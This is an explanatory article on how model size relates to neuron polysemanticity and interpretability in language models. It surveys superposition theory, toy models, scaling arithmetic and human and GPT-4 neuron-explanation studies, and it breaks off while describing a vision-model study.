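# Are small language models more interpretable than large ones? Model size and polysemanticity

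## Neurons, features and what "interpretable" can mean

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. Interpretability research tries to explain how the numbers inside such a network produce its output, and many people in the field expect small models to be easier to explain than large ones. The usual claim is that small models hold concepts more cleanly, and that individual units respond to more unrelated things as models grow. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, made a general version of this claim in an exchange reproduced in the forum post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, saying that transformers with a single layer are easier to interpret than large ones. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, describes superposition (roughly, packing more features into a model than it has room to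 keep apart) as "hypothesized to be more severe in larger models". This remains a hypothesis, and Chris Olah, one of the founders of this line of research, replied to the forum post that in some cases models with more neurons may store fewer features in superposition.

Some neurons are much easier to interpret than others. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a very small model, a single layer with 512 neurons, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. These have no obvious connection, so knowing that the neuron is active tells a researcher very little. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda et al., 2023) describes a more interpretable kind of neuron, which is active on French text and mostly inactive elsewhere. Fixing such a neuron at zero made the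 model worse at predicting French and hardly changed its performance on other text.

The muddled neuron comes from the smaller model. The French neuron is not perfectly clean, because it also fires on French names in English text. It might also respond to something very rare, which nobody could rule out without searching billions of words.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes an update and adds the update on, so that at any point the vector is the running total of everything written so far. This running total is the residual stream. With the normalisation steps left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the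 Inside*, write one layer as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition.

The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens up to that point, takes a weighted average of what it reads from them, and writes the result into the residual stream. The MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron; many papers say feed-forward layer) handles each token separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, which typically yields about four times as many numbers as the stream has. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, which keeps large positive values and squashes negative ones to roughly zero. Finally, it multiplies the result by another matrix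 to get the update. A neuron is one of the numbers the nonlinear function outputs, and it has one activation value for each token.

Some authors use "neuron" for any number inside a network, but Gurnee and colleagues restrict it to the MLP. There, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives training some reason to align meaningful properties with single neurons. No such function acts on the individual coordinates of the residual stream, so one could rotate its whole coordinate system and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. There is therefore no reason to expect the 300th coordinate, for example, to mean anything on its own.

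### What "size" measures

A model's advertised size is its parameter count, the number of values it learned in training. A "0.5B" model has about half a billion parameters. Size can also mean width (the dimension of the residual stream), depth (the number of layers) or the number of neurons.

Researchers who study the effect of size prefer to work within a model family, whose members share a design and a training recipe. Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all its models were trained on the same text in the same order. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, comes in four sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 has versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion, and the smallest Gemma 3 model has 270 million. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 ranges from 0.5 to 72 billion. The weights of all these models are public, so anyone can record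 their activations.

Gurnee and colleagues give the dimensions of the seven Pythia models they studied:

| Model | Layers | Width | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 512 | 12,288 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 768 | 36,864 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 98,304 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 131,072 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 196,608 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 327,680 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 524,288 |

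From top to bottom, the parameter count rises about a hundredfold, the neuron count 43-fold, and the width only eightfold, so any claim about crowding depends on whether features are counted per neuron or per dimension of the residual stream. If the number of features a model represents grew fiftyfold over that range, there would be slightly more features per neuron but about six times as many per dimension. Two researchers could therefore report quite different trends from the same models.

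Depth follows model size even less consistently. Pythia 1B has fewer layers than Pythia 410M, and *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists 28 layers for Qwen2.5-7B and 36 for Qwen2.5-3B. Models of different sizes therefore often differ in their proportions of depth to width as well.

### Features, concepts and directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, whether or not people have a name for it. A concept is a property that people can name. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives examples of concepts as shallow as "words starting with anti-" and as broad as legal terminology. Usage varies, and Barez and colleagues nearly swap the two words. They use "concept" for something that need not have a human description, and "feature" for the model's representation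 of a concept that does have one.

Much of the field assumes that models represent many features as directions. Take all the activations at some layer as points in a space with one axis per number. A concept direction is a direction in that space along which the concept's presence can be read: the further a token's activations lie along it, the more strongly the concept is present. According to *From Stories to Features* (2026), a common way to find one is to subtract averages,

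v = (mean activation on texts with the concept) − (mean activation on texts without it)

and the strength of the concept in a new activation h is then the projection of h onto v. A single neuron is the special case of a direction that runs exactly along one axis.

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, like the one for citations and Korean, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish a neuron for knives, forks and spoons, which are facets of one meaning, from a neuron for dice and poetry, but they concede that the line between the two kinds is subjective. A commenter under the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little physics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. Because it goes up both when things get warmer and when two gases mix, the researcher labels it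 polysemantic, although it represents a single concept.

### An observation and a proposed cause

Researchers observe polysemanticity by looking at what activates a neuron. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Some neurons must then serve several features, so superposition implies polysemanticity, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

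Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and its text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Only one feature occurs at a time, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens. Its average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even though there is no superposition.

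One can demonstrate polysemanticity by studying a single neuron, but demonstrating superposition requires showing that a whole layer represents more features than it has neurons. Nobody has a full inventory of the features in a language model, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Finding more polysemantic neurons in larger models would therefore not by itself show that superposition had increased, since something else could be the cause.

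### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for a concept that the researcher has chosen. To test for French, researchers collect passages labelled French or not French, run them through the model, record the activations at some layer, and train a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier does well on passages it has not seen, the activations contain information about whether the text is French. A sparse probe can use at most k neurons. With k = 1 it picks out the single most predictive neuron, and comparing small k with large k shows how widely the information is spread across neurons. The results depend on the labelled examples. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe for politicians may learn to detect people's names if its counterexamples are random words. A successful probe also does not prove that the model uses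 the information the probe found.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts without a list of concepts. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum,

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where x is the activation vector, b a constant, each d a direction from a large learned dictionary, and each f the strength of that direction for this particular x. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and also penalises the total of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, so that any one token uses only a few entries. Someone then looks at the texts that switch an entry on and tries to say what it stands for. Bricken and colleagues rewrote their 512 neurons mainly with a dictionary of 4,096 entries, but they also trained dictionaries with as few as 512 and as many as 131,072. The researcher picks that number, which means that the size of the dictionary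 is not a count of the model's features, even though most papers call the entries "features".

The appeal of SAEs depends on neurons being a bad unit of analysis, which is disputed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

### Four questions in one word

"More interpretable" can mean at least four things. One is that a typical neuron carries fewer unrelated features. People who call large models more polysemantic mean that their neurons carry more of them. The number of features per neuron matters most to someone trying to understand a network one neuron at a time.

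Interpretability can also mean how cleanly a concept can be read as a direction in a layer's activations, whether or not that direction lines up with a neuron. This depends on interference, the error that one feature causes in the reading of another because their directions overlap. A layer full of polysemantic neurons may still allow near-perfect readings.

"Interpretable" can also mean that researchers can trace a behaviour to its causes. They look for a circuit, a set of components that together carry out one behaviour, such as working out that the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". In one common approach, a circuit counts as found if a small set of attention heads and MLP layers is enough to reproduce the model's performance on many such sentences. Larger models have more components to search (Pythia 70M has 48 attention heads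 and Pythia 6.9B has 1,024), but the behaviour itself does not necessarily involve more of them.

Finally, a model's interpretability may depend on how much there is to understand in total. A commenter on the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" post suggested that researchers may be able to explain nearly everything a tiny transformer does because it does so little. As models grow, the share that people can explain could fall even as the amount they can explain rises. The share matters to someone who wants a complete account of a model, but a researcher who only wants to know how the model handles one task has little reason to care how much there is to understand in total.

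The answers can differ even in a toy case. Model A has two neurons and two features, French and Python code. French sets the neurons to (2, 1) and code sets them to (1, 2). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But twice the first neuron minus the second gives 3 for French and 0 for code, and it still gives 3 when both features are present if their effects add up. French can therefore be read without error, and so can code, by swapping the neurons in the formula. This is a variant of a case in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, where there are no more features than neurons, but the features don't align with individual neurons.

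Model B also has two neurons, but three features. French sets the neurons to (1, 0), while code and poetry both set them to (0, 1). The first neuron is monosemantic, and the average is 1.5 features per neuron, against 2 in model A, so model B is cleaner by that measure. But no direction separates code from poetry, because their activations are identical, and there are three features to account for instead of two. A researcher would therefore prefer model B for reading neurons one at a time but model A for using probes.

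## Whether theory predicts more polysemanticity in larger models

The usual argument that larger models should be more polysemantic has four steps:

1. Larger models learn more features.
2. The number of features grows faster than the number of neurons.
3. So each neuron in a larger model carries more features.
4. So larger models are harder to read.

If the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons as models get larger, the average number of features per neuron (the load) rises. That makes larger models harder to interpret only if load is what makes a model hard to interpret. The argument also doesn't explain why a model would put several features on one neuron instead of learning the most useful features and leaving out the rest.

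### When sharing a direction pays

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied that question with very small networks. Each network is trained to squeeze a list of numbers, which stand for features, through a narrow layer and then rebuild the list. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers invented some. Each invented feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The more often a feature is zero, the sparser it is.

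With n features and a hidden layer of m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, the network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x is the list of features, h the hidden layer and x′ the attempt to rebuild x. Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature. To read a feature back, the network projects h onto that feature's direction and adds a constant from b. The ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on features that the researchers made more important.

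The smallest interesting case has two features and one hidden dimension. The network can keep the first feature and drop the second, or it can point the two in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. Suppose they point in opposite directions and only the first feature is active, at 0.8. Then h is 0.8, which is correct for the first feature, and the ReLU turns the second feature's value of −0.8 into 0, which is also correct. The outputs are wrong only when both features are active. If their values are 0.8 and 0.5, h is 0.3, so the network outputs 0.3 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

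Let p be the probability that a feature is active, and let both features matter equally. If the network drops the second feature, the best it can do is output that feature's average value, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. If it gives the features opposite directions and sets b to zero, it makes errors only when both are active, which happens with probability p², and the expected error is p²/3. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below 4/7. When features are active 5% of the time, the error is about 19 times smaller.

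Without the ReLU, the reading of −0.8 would count as an error every time the first feature was active, and the network, being linear, would never gain by representing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of differing importance and two hidden dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the others. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. When each was zero 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon.

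The hidden layer of these networks has directions but no neurons, so the researchers also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer. It had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented a single feature. As features became rarer, a few neurons began to represent several of the less important ones. When each feature was active in only one in a thousand inputs, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

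This gives the scaling argument a plausible mechanism. Language contains a vast number of rare features. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have learned about people, including some of the paper's authors, who are presumably mentioned in far fewer than one in a million tokens. If a larger model differs from a smaller one mainly in having learned more of these rare features, then its extra features are the kind that end up sharing neurons.

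But the mechanism depends on how rare features are, and model size matters only through the guess about which features a larger model adds. When Elhage and colleagues held sparsity fixed and kept many more features available than dimensions, doubling the number of hidden dimensions doubled the number of features learned, so the number of features per dimension stayed the same.

In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) found that load did change with width in the same kind of network, using 10,000 equally common features with about 50 active at a time. Narrow networks represented some features and left out the rest, even though all were equally useful. As width increased, the number of features per dimension rose, peaking at around the width where every feature had a direction. Beyond that width it fell, because the same 10,000 features were spread over more dimensions.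 When some features were rarer than others, the network represented the common ones first and needed more width to represent them all. Whether load rises or falls with width therefore depends on whether the data still contain features worth adding.

### How fast features would have to grow

For the argument to hold in real networks, the number of features must grow faster than the number of neurons or residual stream dimensions. From Pythia 70M to Pythia 6.9B, the parameter count grows about 99-fold, the number of neurons about 43-fold, and the number of residual stream dimensions about 8-fold. Suppose the number of features grows as some power of the parameter count. Since 99 to the power 0.82 is about 43 and 99 to the power 0.45 is about 8, that power must be above about 0.82 for features per neuron to rise, and above about 0.45 for features per dimension to rise.

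| If the number of features grows as | Features | Features per neuron | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| parameters | × 99 | × 2.3 | × 12 |
| parameters to the power 0.5 | × 9.9 | × 0.23 | × 1.2 |
| parameters to the power 0.4 | × 6.3 | × 0.15 | × 0.78 |

In the middle row, the larger model's neurons are less than a quarter as crowded as the smaller model's, while its residual stream is slightly more crowded. (Strictly, the features to count for the residual stream are those present at one layer, and for neurons those in the whole model. The table assumes that both grow at the same rate.)

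The thresholds are rough. The tables that turn tokens into vectors and back hold most of Pythia 70M's parameters but only a small part of the largest model's. Without these tables, the parameter count rises about 340-fold, and the thresholds drop to 0.64 per neuron and 0.36 per dimension. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across several model families, the number of neurons grows from about 40,000 to 2 million as models grow from 100 million to 30 billion parameters. Those figures give a threshold of 0.69 per neuron.

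Nobody has counted any language model's features, so the real power can't be measured, but theorists have worked out some limits. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of problems, including logical operations on pairs of features, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The number of parameters it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They conclude that a network's parameter count is a good estimate of the number of features it computes. If trained language models followed that rule, the top row of the table would be roughly right, and the load per neuron would about double across the Pythia family.

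That is the best theoretical support for the claim that the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons, but it concerns what networks of a given size can compute. Training may leave much of that capacity unused, and how much may vary with size. Storing features also takes far fewer neurons than computing them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, a 2026 theory paper, shows that if only a few features are active at once, a layer can hold a number of them exponential in its number of neurons, and a linear readout can still recover them. This limit is so high that it barely constrains how many features a real model has.

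### More features with less interference

Larger models predict text better, which may be because they have learned more features. The quantization model of scaling, for example, assumes that they learn discrete skills in order of usefulness. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, describe another way for a wider model to improve. They gave the toy network's features different frequencies and changed the training rule to adjust the amount of superposition directly.

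With weak superposition, the network represented only the most frequent features. Almost all of its error came from the features it left out, and wider networks did better because they left out fewer. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature at every width tested. Its error came from interference, which decreased with width because the features' directions overlapped less. Since performance improved here without any increase in the number of features represented, better performance alone does not show that larger models represent more features.

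The reason for the falling overlap is geometric. Measure the overlap of two directions by the dot product of unit vectors along them, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when they coincide. If ν directions share a space of m dimensions, and ν is larger than m, then at least one pair must overlap by

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

or more. When ν is much larger than m, this is close to 1/√m, and the number of features drops out. In the trained networks, the frequent features came close to this bound, with squared overlaps that fell in proportion to 1/m.

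Qwen2.5-0.5B has a width of 896, which gives a typical overlap of about 0.033. Qwen2.5-7B has a width of 3,584, which gives about 0.017. Suppose, for illustration, that the small model represents 10,000 features and the large one a million. The large model then has 279 features per dimension and the small one 11, a ratio of about 25. Yet the formula gives an overlap of 0.017 for the large model and 0.032 for the small one, so any two features in the large model still interfere about half as much. However, for width m, only about m²/2 directions can all keep their overlaps down to the bound. That limit is roughly 400,000 directions for the small model and 6.4 million for the large one.

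Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of real models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The feature's direction was the token's row in the final matrix, which converts the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the −1 that the toy model predicts.

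This is good evidence that wider models keep a fixed set of directions further apart, but it has little bearing on whether the number of features grows with model size, because a vocabulary does not grow with the model. With a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, Pythia 70M has about 98 tokens per dimension and Pythia 6.9B about 12, so the larger model has fewer features of this kind per dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, adds that the 1/width prediction assumes directions spread almost evenly through the space and depends on how feature frequencies are distributed. In the toy model, loss fell faster than 1/width when a few features were much more common than the rest.

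A probe for one feature also picks up a little noise from every other active feature. If k other features are active at strength 1, and their overlaps with the probe are as likely to be positive as negative, the noise is typically about √(k/m). With 20 active features, that comes to 0.15 in the 0.5B model and 0.075 in the 7B model. If the 7B model has 80 features active on text where the 0.5B model has 20, the two have equal noise, and with more than 80 the 7B model is noisier.

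So the concept directions of a larger model are cleaner only if the number of active features grows more slowly than the width. That number might grow quickly if a larger model represents a sentence about a court case with many more details (the jurisdiction, the stage of the proceedings, the tone of the judge), or slowly if the extra features concern topics that rarely come up. The number of active features matters more than the noise formula alone suggests. Guo and colleagues calculate that once every feature has a direction, the total error grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, because there are more readings to get wrong and each is noisier.

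### The same load with different neurons

Load per neuron does not determine how polysemantic the neurons are, either. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks to recover 512 features from an input of 64 numbers, using a layer whose size they varied. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response to all the features. With the set of features fixed, adding neurons produced more monosemantic neurons. Based on this result, we would expect a larger model to be easier to interpret if it had nothing new to learn.

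They also compared networks of the same size, each with 1,024 neurons for 512 features, enough for two neurons per feature. At the highest learning rate (the size of the steps that training takes), 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and five had two. At low learning rates, training reached the same loss through a different solution, with many polysemantic neurons. Developers usually train larger language models at lower learning rates, so if anything similar happens there, neurons could become more polysemantic with size for a reason unrelated to how many features the model has.

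An average can also hide opposite trends within one model. Dravid and colleagues propose a mathematical model in which features compete for neurons and differ steeply in importance. The most important features get neurons almost to themselves, while the rest share neurons. The model assumes that features outnumber neurons at every size. As the network grows, monosemantic neurons become more numerous and more selective, but their number grows more slowly than the total. A large model would then have both more monosemantic neurons than a small one and a higher proportion of polysemantic ones. It would be easier to find a neuron that detects a particular concept in the large model, even though a neuron picked at random would more often be polysemantic.

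### The valley of confused abstractions

These arguments all assume that a model has clean features and only needs room for them, but a weak model may not have clean features at all. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, reports Olah's curve of how interpretability might change as models get stronger. On this curve, very simple models, such as a linear regression, are easy to understand because one can read off their coefficients. Somewhat stronger models are hard to understand because they lack the capacity to express the right concepts and use confused ones that only roughly track them. Even stronger models, up to around human-level performance, have crisp concepts that people recognise. Beyond that level, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

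The dip in the middle of this curve is the "valley of confused abstractions". If a small language model sits in the valley, its neurons could look polysemantic because the model relies on a mixture of bad heuristics, and making it larger would help. The forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* describes an earlier view of GPT-2 as such a model, too small to fully grasp that "cheese" and "fromage" mean the same thing. Superposition would also make the small model's neurons hard to read, but because good features share them. A researcher who sees a neuron fire on seemingly unrelated texts cannot easily tell which of these is the cause.

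The evidence for the curve was Olah's finding that stronger image models had more recognisable concepts. Daniel Filan, in a later review under Hubinger's post, doubted that this was strong evidence, since nobody understood in detail how the networks built those concepts. Filan also argued that a system can use easily understood concepts that are hard to find. People understand each other's concepts, but neuroscientists still cannot recover all the details of those concepts from the brain's wiring. A large language model could likewise have crisper concepts than a small one and still be harder to reverse-engineer.

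Nanda went further and doubted that the valley exists for language models at all, because tiny image models had turned out to be very hard to interpret and tiny transformers fairly easy. The original poster thought the two observations might be compatible, because a one-layer transformer could be simple enough to sit before the valley while today's large models are still in it. A commenter put the easy end of the curve even earlier, at models that only count which words occur in a text, and suspected that every language model so far had gone deeper into the valley. Any of these views can fit the curve because nobody has specified where a given model belongs on it.

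Olah replied that people should not take the graph too seriously, since he had made it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition. He still thought that some models become harder and then easier to understand as they grow, but he listed several possible causes besides confused concepts. The weaker models might have overfitted, meaning that they had learned accidental patterns in their training data. Overfitted features are rare because they respond to very specific cases. This rarity makes them ideal for superposition, so overfitting and superposition could reinforce each other. The pattern might also be specific to vision models. For language models, he thought superposition was the main cause, because their features seem to be much sparser.

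The horizontal axis of the curve is a model's strength, which is not the same as its parameter count. Some researchers expect the larger of two equally capable models to be easier to interpret, because it has more room for the same features. That fits what Jermyn and colleagues found when they added neurons and kept the features fixed. In practice, developers make models larger to make them more capable, and the features this adds may use up the extra room.

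Theory alone therefore does not determine whether polysemanticity rises or falls with size. Elhage and colleagues leave open whether superposition would disappear in a large enough model, affect a constant fraction of features or increase. The answer depends on how common and how useful each feature of language is, and they suggest that estimating this would probably require training models of many sizes.

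## How understandable single neurons are to people and to AI explainers

Theory doesn't settle how model size affects interpretability, so researchers have to examine neurons in models of different sizes. The most direct way is to show a person or another language model the text that activates a neuron and ask whether the neuron's behavior makes sense.

### People reading a neuron's strongest activations

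Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, compared neurons at five model sizes, although size was not their main interest. They had changed the nonlinear function in the MLP to try to make neurons easier to interpret, and used ordinary models as a baseline. The models had 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. At each size they took 60 random neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from an altered one.

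For each neuron, one of the authors looked at about 20 snippets of text on which it fired strongly, with the firings highlighted. After one or two minutes, the rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase relating to music, explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The neurons appeared in random order, and raters did not know which model each one came from.

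In the ordinary models, about 35% of neurons passed at every size from 1 to 40 layers, and 33% passed at 64 layers. Taken at face value, a neuron picked at random is about as easy to interpret in a very large model as in a tiny one. (There are many more neurons left over, though. If 65% of neurons failed the test at every size in the Pythia family, that would be about 8,000 neurons in Pythia 70M and 341,000 in Pythia 6.9B.)

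Sixty neurons is a small sample, however. If the true share is 35%, the standard error of the measured share is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 60), or about 6 percentage points. The 95% margin is then about 12 points either way for one model and about 17 points for the difference between two. The two-point drop at 64 layers is therefore compatible with anything from a 19-point fall to a 15-point rise. A straight line fitted through all five sizes, treated as evenly spaced, would still leave a margin of about 15 points on the change from the smallest model to the largest. So the study rules out a fall from 35% to 10% but could easily have missed a fall from 35% to 25%.

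The raters also differed from each other more than the models did. One of the three marked about 20% of the ordinary neurons as interpretable, while the other two marked about 40%. When the researchers discussed this after unblinding the data, the strict rater seemed to have been less willing to ignore small activations.

The altered models did change with size. They used a function called a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

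SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of values in the layer, and softmax converts it into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest values getting most of the total. Multiplying each value by its share suppresses the weaker neurons, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size, while a feature on one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), barely changes. This favors features on single neurons during training. About 60% of neurons passed in the altered models with up to 40 layers, but only 42% passed at 64 layers. Pooling the four smaller models gives a margin of error of about 14 points on that 18-point fall, so it is probably not just chance.

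Elhage and colleagues did not know what caused the fall, but they suggested two possibilities. Neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which would still be interpretable but which a rater is less likely to recognise in a minute or two. The researchers had the impression that the 64-layer model did represent more sophisticated concepts. Alternatively, something about very deep models or how they train may weaken the effect of SoLU.

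The idea about sophisticated concepts seems to predict a fall in the ordinary models too, but the raters found hardly any. The sample was so small that this is only weak evidence against the idea. If the share had fallen by the same proportion as in the altered models, it would have dropped from 35% to about 25%, which is within the margin of error of the 33% that the raters found.

### The trouble with looking only at the top

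Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about this measure. A neuron's strongest activations only show whether it is monosemantic when it fires strongly. The researchers had hoped that neurons that are monosemantic when firing strongly would also tend to be monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, at least for models designed to have clean top activations.

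A neuron might reach an activation of 10 on French text and 6 on Python code, recipes and court rulings. Its 20 strongest snippets would all be in French, so it would pass the 80% test, even though it may fire mostly on other text. A neuron that reaches 10 on both French and Python and responds to nothing else would fail, despite having half as many features. The share of neurons that pass can therefore change with model size because the relative strengths of features change, even if the number of features per neuron stays the same.

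Something like this seems to happen in the altered models. SoLU on its own made them perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, so the researchers added a normalisation step after it, which rescales the layer's output. This restored the performance but also amplified small activations that SoLU had suppressed. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Most of its activations fitted that description before the normalisation step, but many more of the weak ones were unrelated after it. The check was informal, and the researcher knew which examples were which, but it suggests that weak activations were carrying other features. The raters had judged the neurons on their activations before the normalisation.

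### GPT-4 as explainer and judge

At a minute or two per neuron, people can't get through a whole model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work with GPT-4 and applied it to all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees text with the neuron's activation next to each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
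2. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It sees only the explanation and some other text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations over all the tokens. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the neuron and about 0 if they are useless.

In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) add that the explainer worked from the neuron's 20 strongest examples out of 50,000. Scoring used five of the neuron's strongest texts and five random ones. The researchers also ran a second test, in which they replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed. They used correlation for most of the work because it required less computation and agreed reasonably well with this test.

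Most explanations scored poorly, with an average of 0.151, but OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8. OpenAI also tried the method on models of different sizes and reported in its summary that it works poorly for larger ones. Atkinson and Feucht write that scores "plummet" as the explained model grows. This trend is much clearer than the one in the SoLU study, and people often cite it as evidence that neurons in larger models are more polysemantic.

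OpenAI's released data can't confirm the trend. They include explanations for both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, but according to the release notes, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the methods differed slightly and the results are not directly comparable. The notes also say that, because of a bug, the researchers ran the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of the models' nonlinear function, which changed the activations that GPT-4 was explaining.

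### How much a good score is worth

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested how accurate high-scoring explanations are. They took a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. To check whether each neuron fires on what its explanation describes, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 matching words or phrases and put them into sentences. To check whether it fires on anything else, they searched a large corpus for text that activated it and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text matched the explanation.

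The neurons fired on 64% of the text that matched their explanations, and the explanations covered only 50% of the text that made the neurons fire. One neuron was explained as responding to days of the week. It fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, the GPT-4 score was almost uncorrelated with how well an explanation did in the audit (the correlation was −0.1).

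The scoring method makes such mistakes hard to catch. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%.

The audit is strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 wrote its explanations mostly from strong activations. Some of the unexplained firings may therefore be weak. But a neuron with one strong feature and several weak ones would also produce this pattern.

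Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, they gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about another year. If that neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found little or no such effect. The neurons may still matter, because the model may spread information about the year over many neurons, so that changing one has little effect.

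Another weakness of the score is that a simulator can do fairly well just by recognising which passages activate a neuron, without knowing which words in them do. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reanalysed 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. In OpenAI's files, the five texts that activate a neuron most strongly come first. Predicting activity on every token of those five texts and none anywhere else, without using an explanation, gives an average score of 0.227. GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160 on the same neurons. GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts, so it could not have used this shortcut. How much recognising the right passages helps depends on how a neuron's activity is distributed over texts, which could vary with model size.

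The explanations contain information about the neurons, though. Chen had Jev, a newer commercial model, use them to simulate the neurons, and it scored 0.197. When Chen replaced each explanation with another neuron's, the score dropped to 0.017.

### The same question for vision models

In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran a much larger study with human judges, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They tested 767 units (the vision counterpart of neurons) from nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. They thought larger models might be easier to interpret because having more units reduces the need for superposition.

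Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new images would activate the unit more, so random guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, and about 30 people judged each unit.

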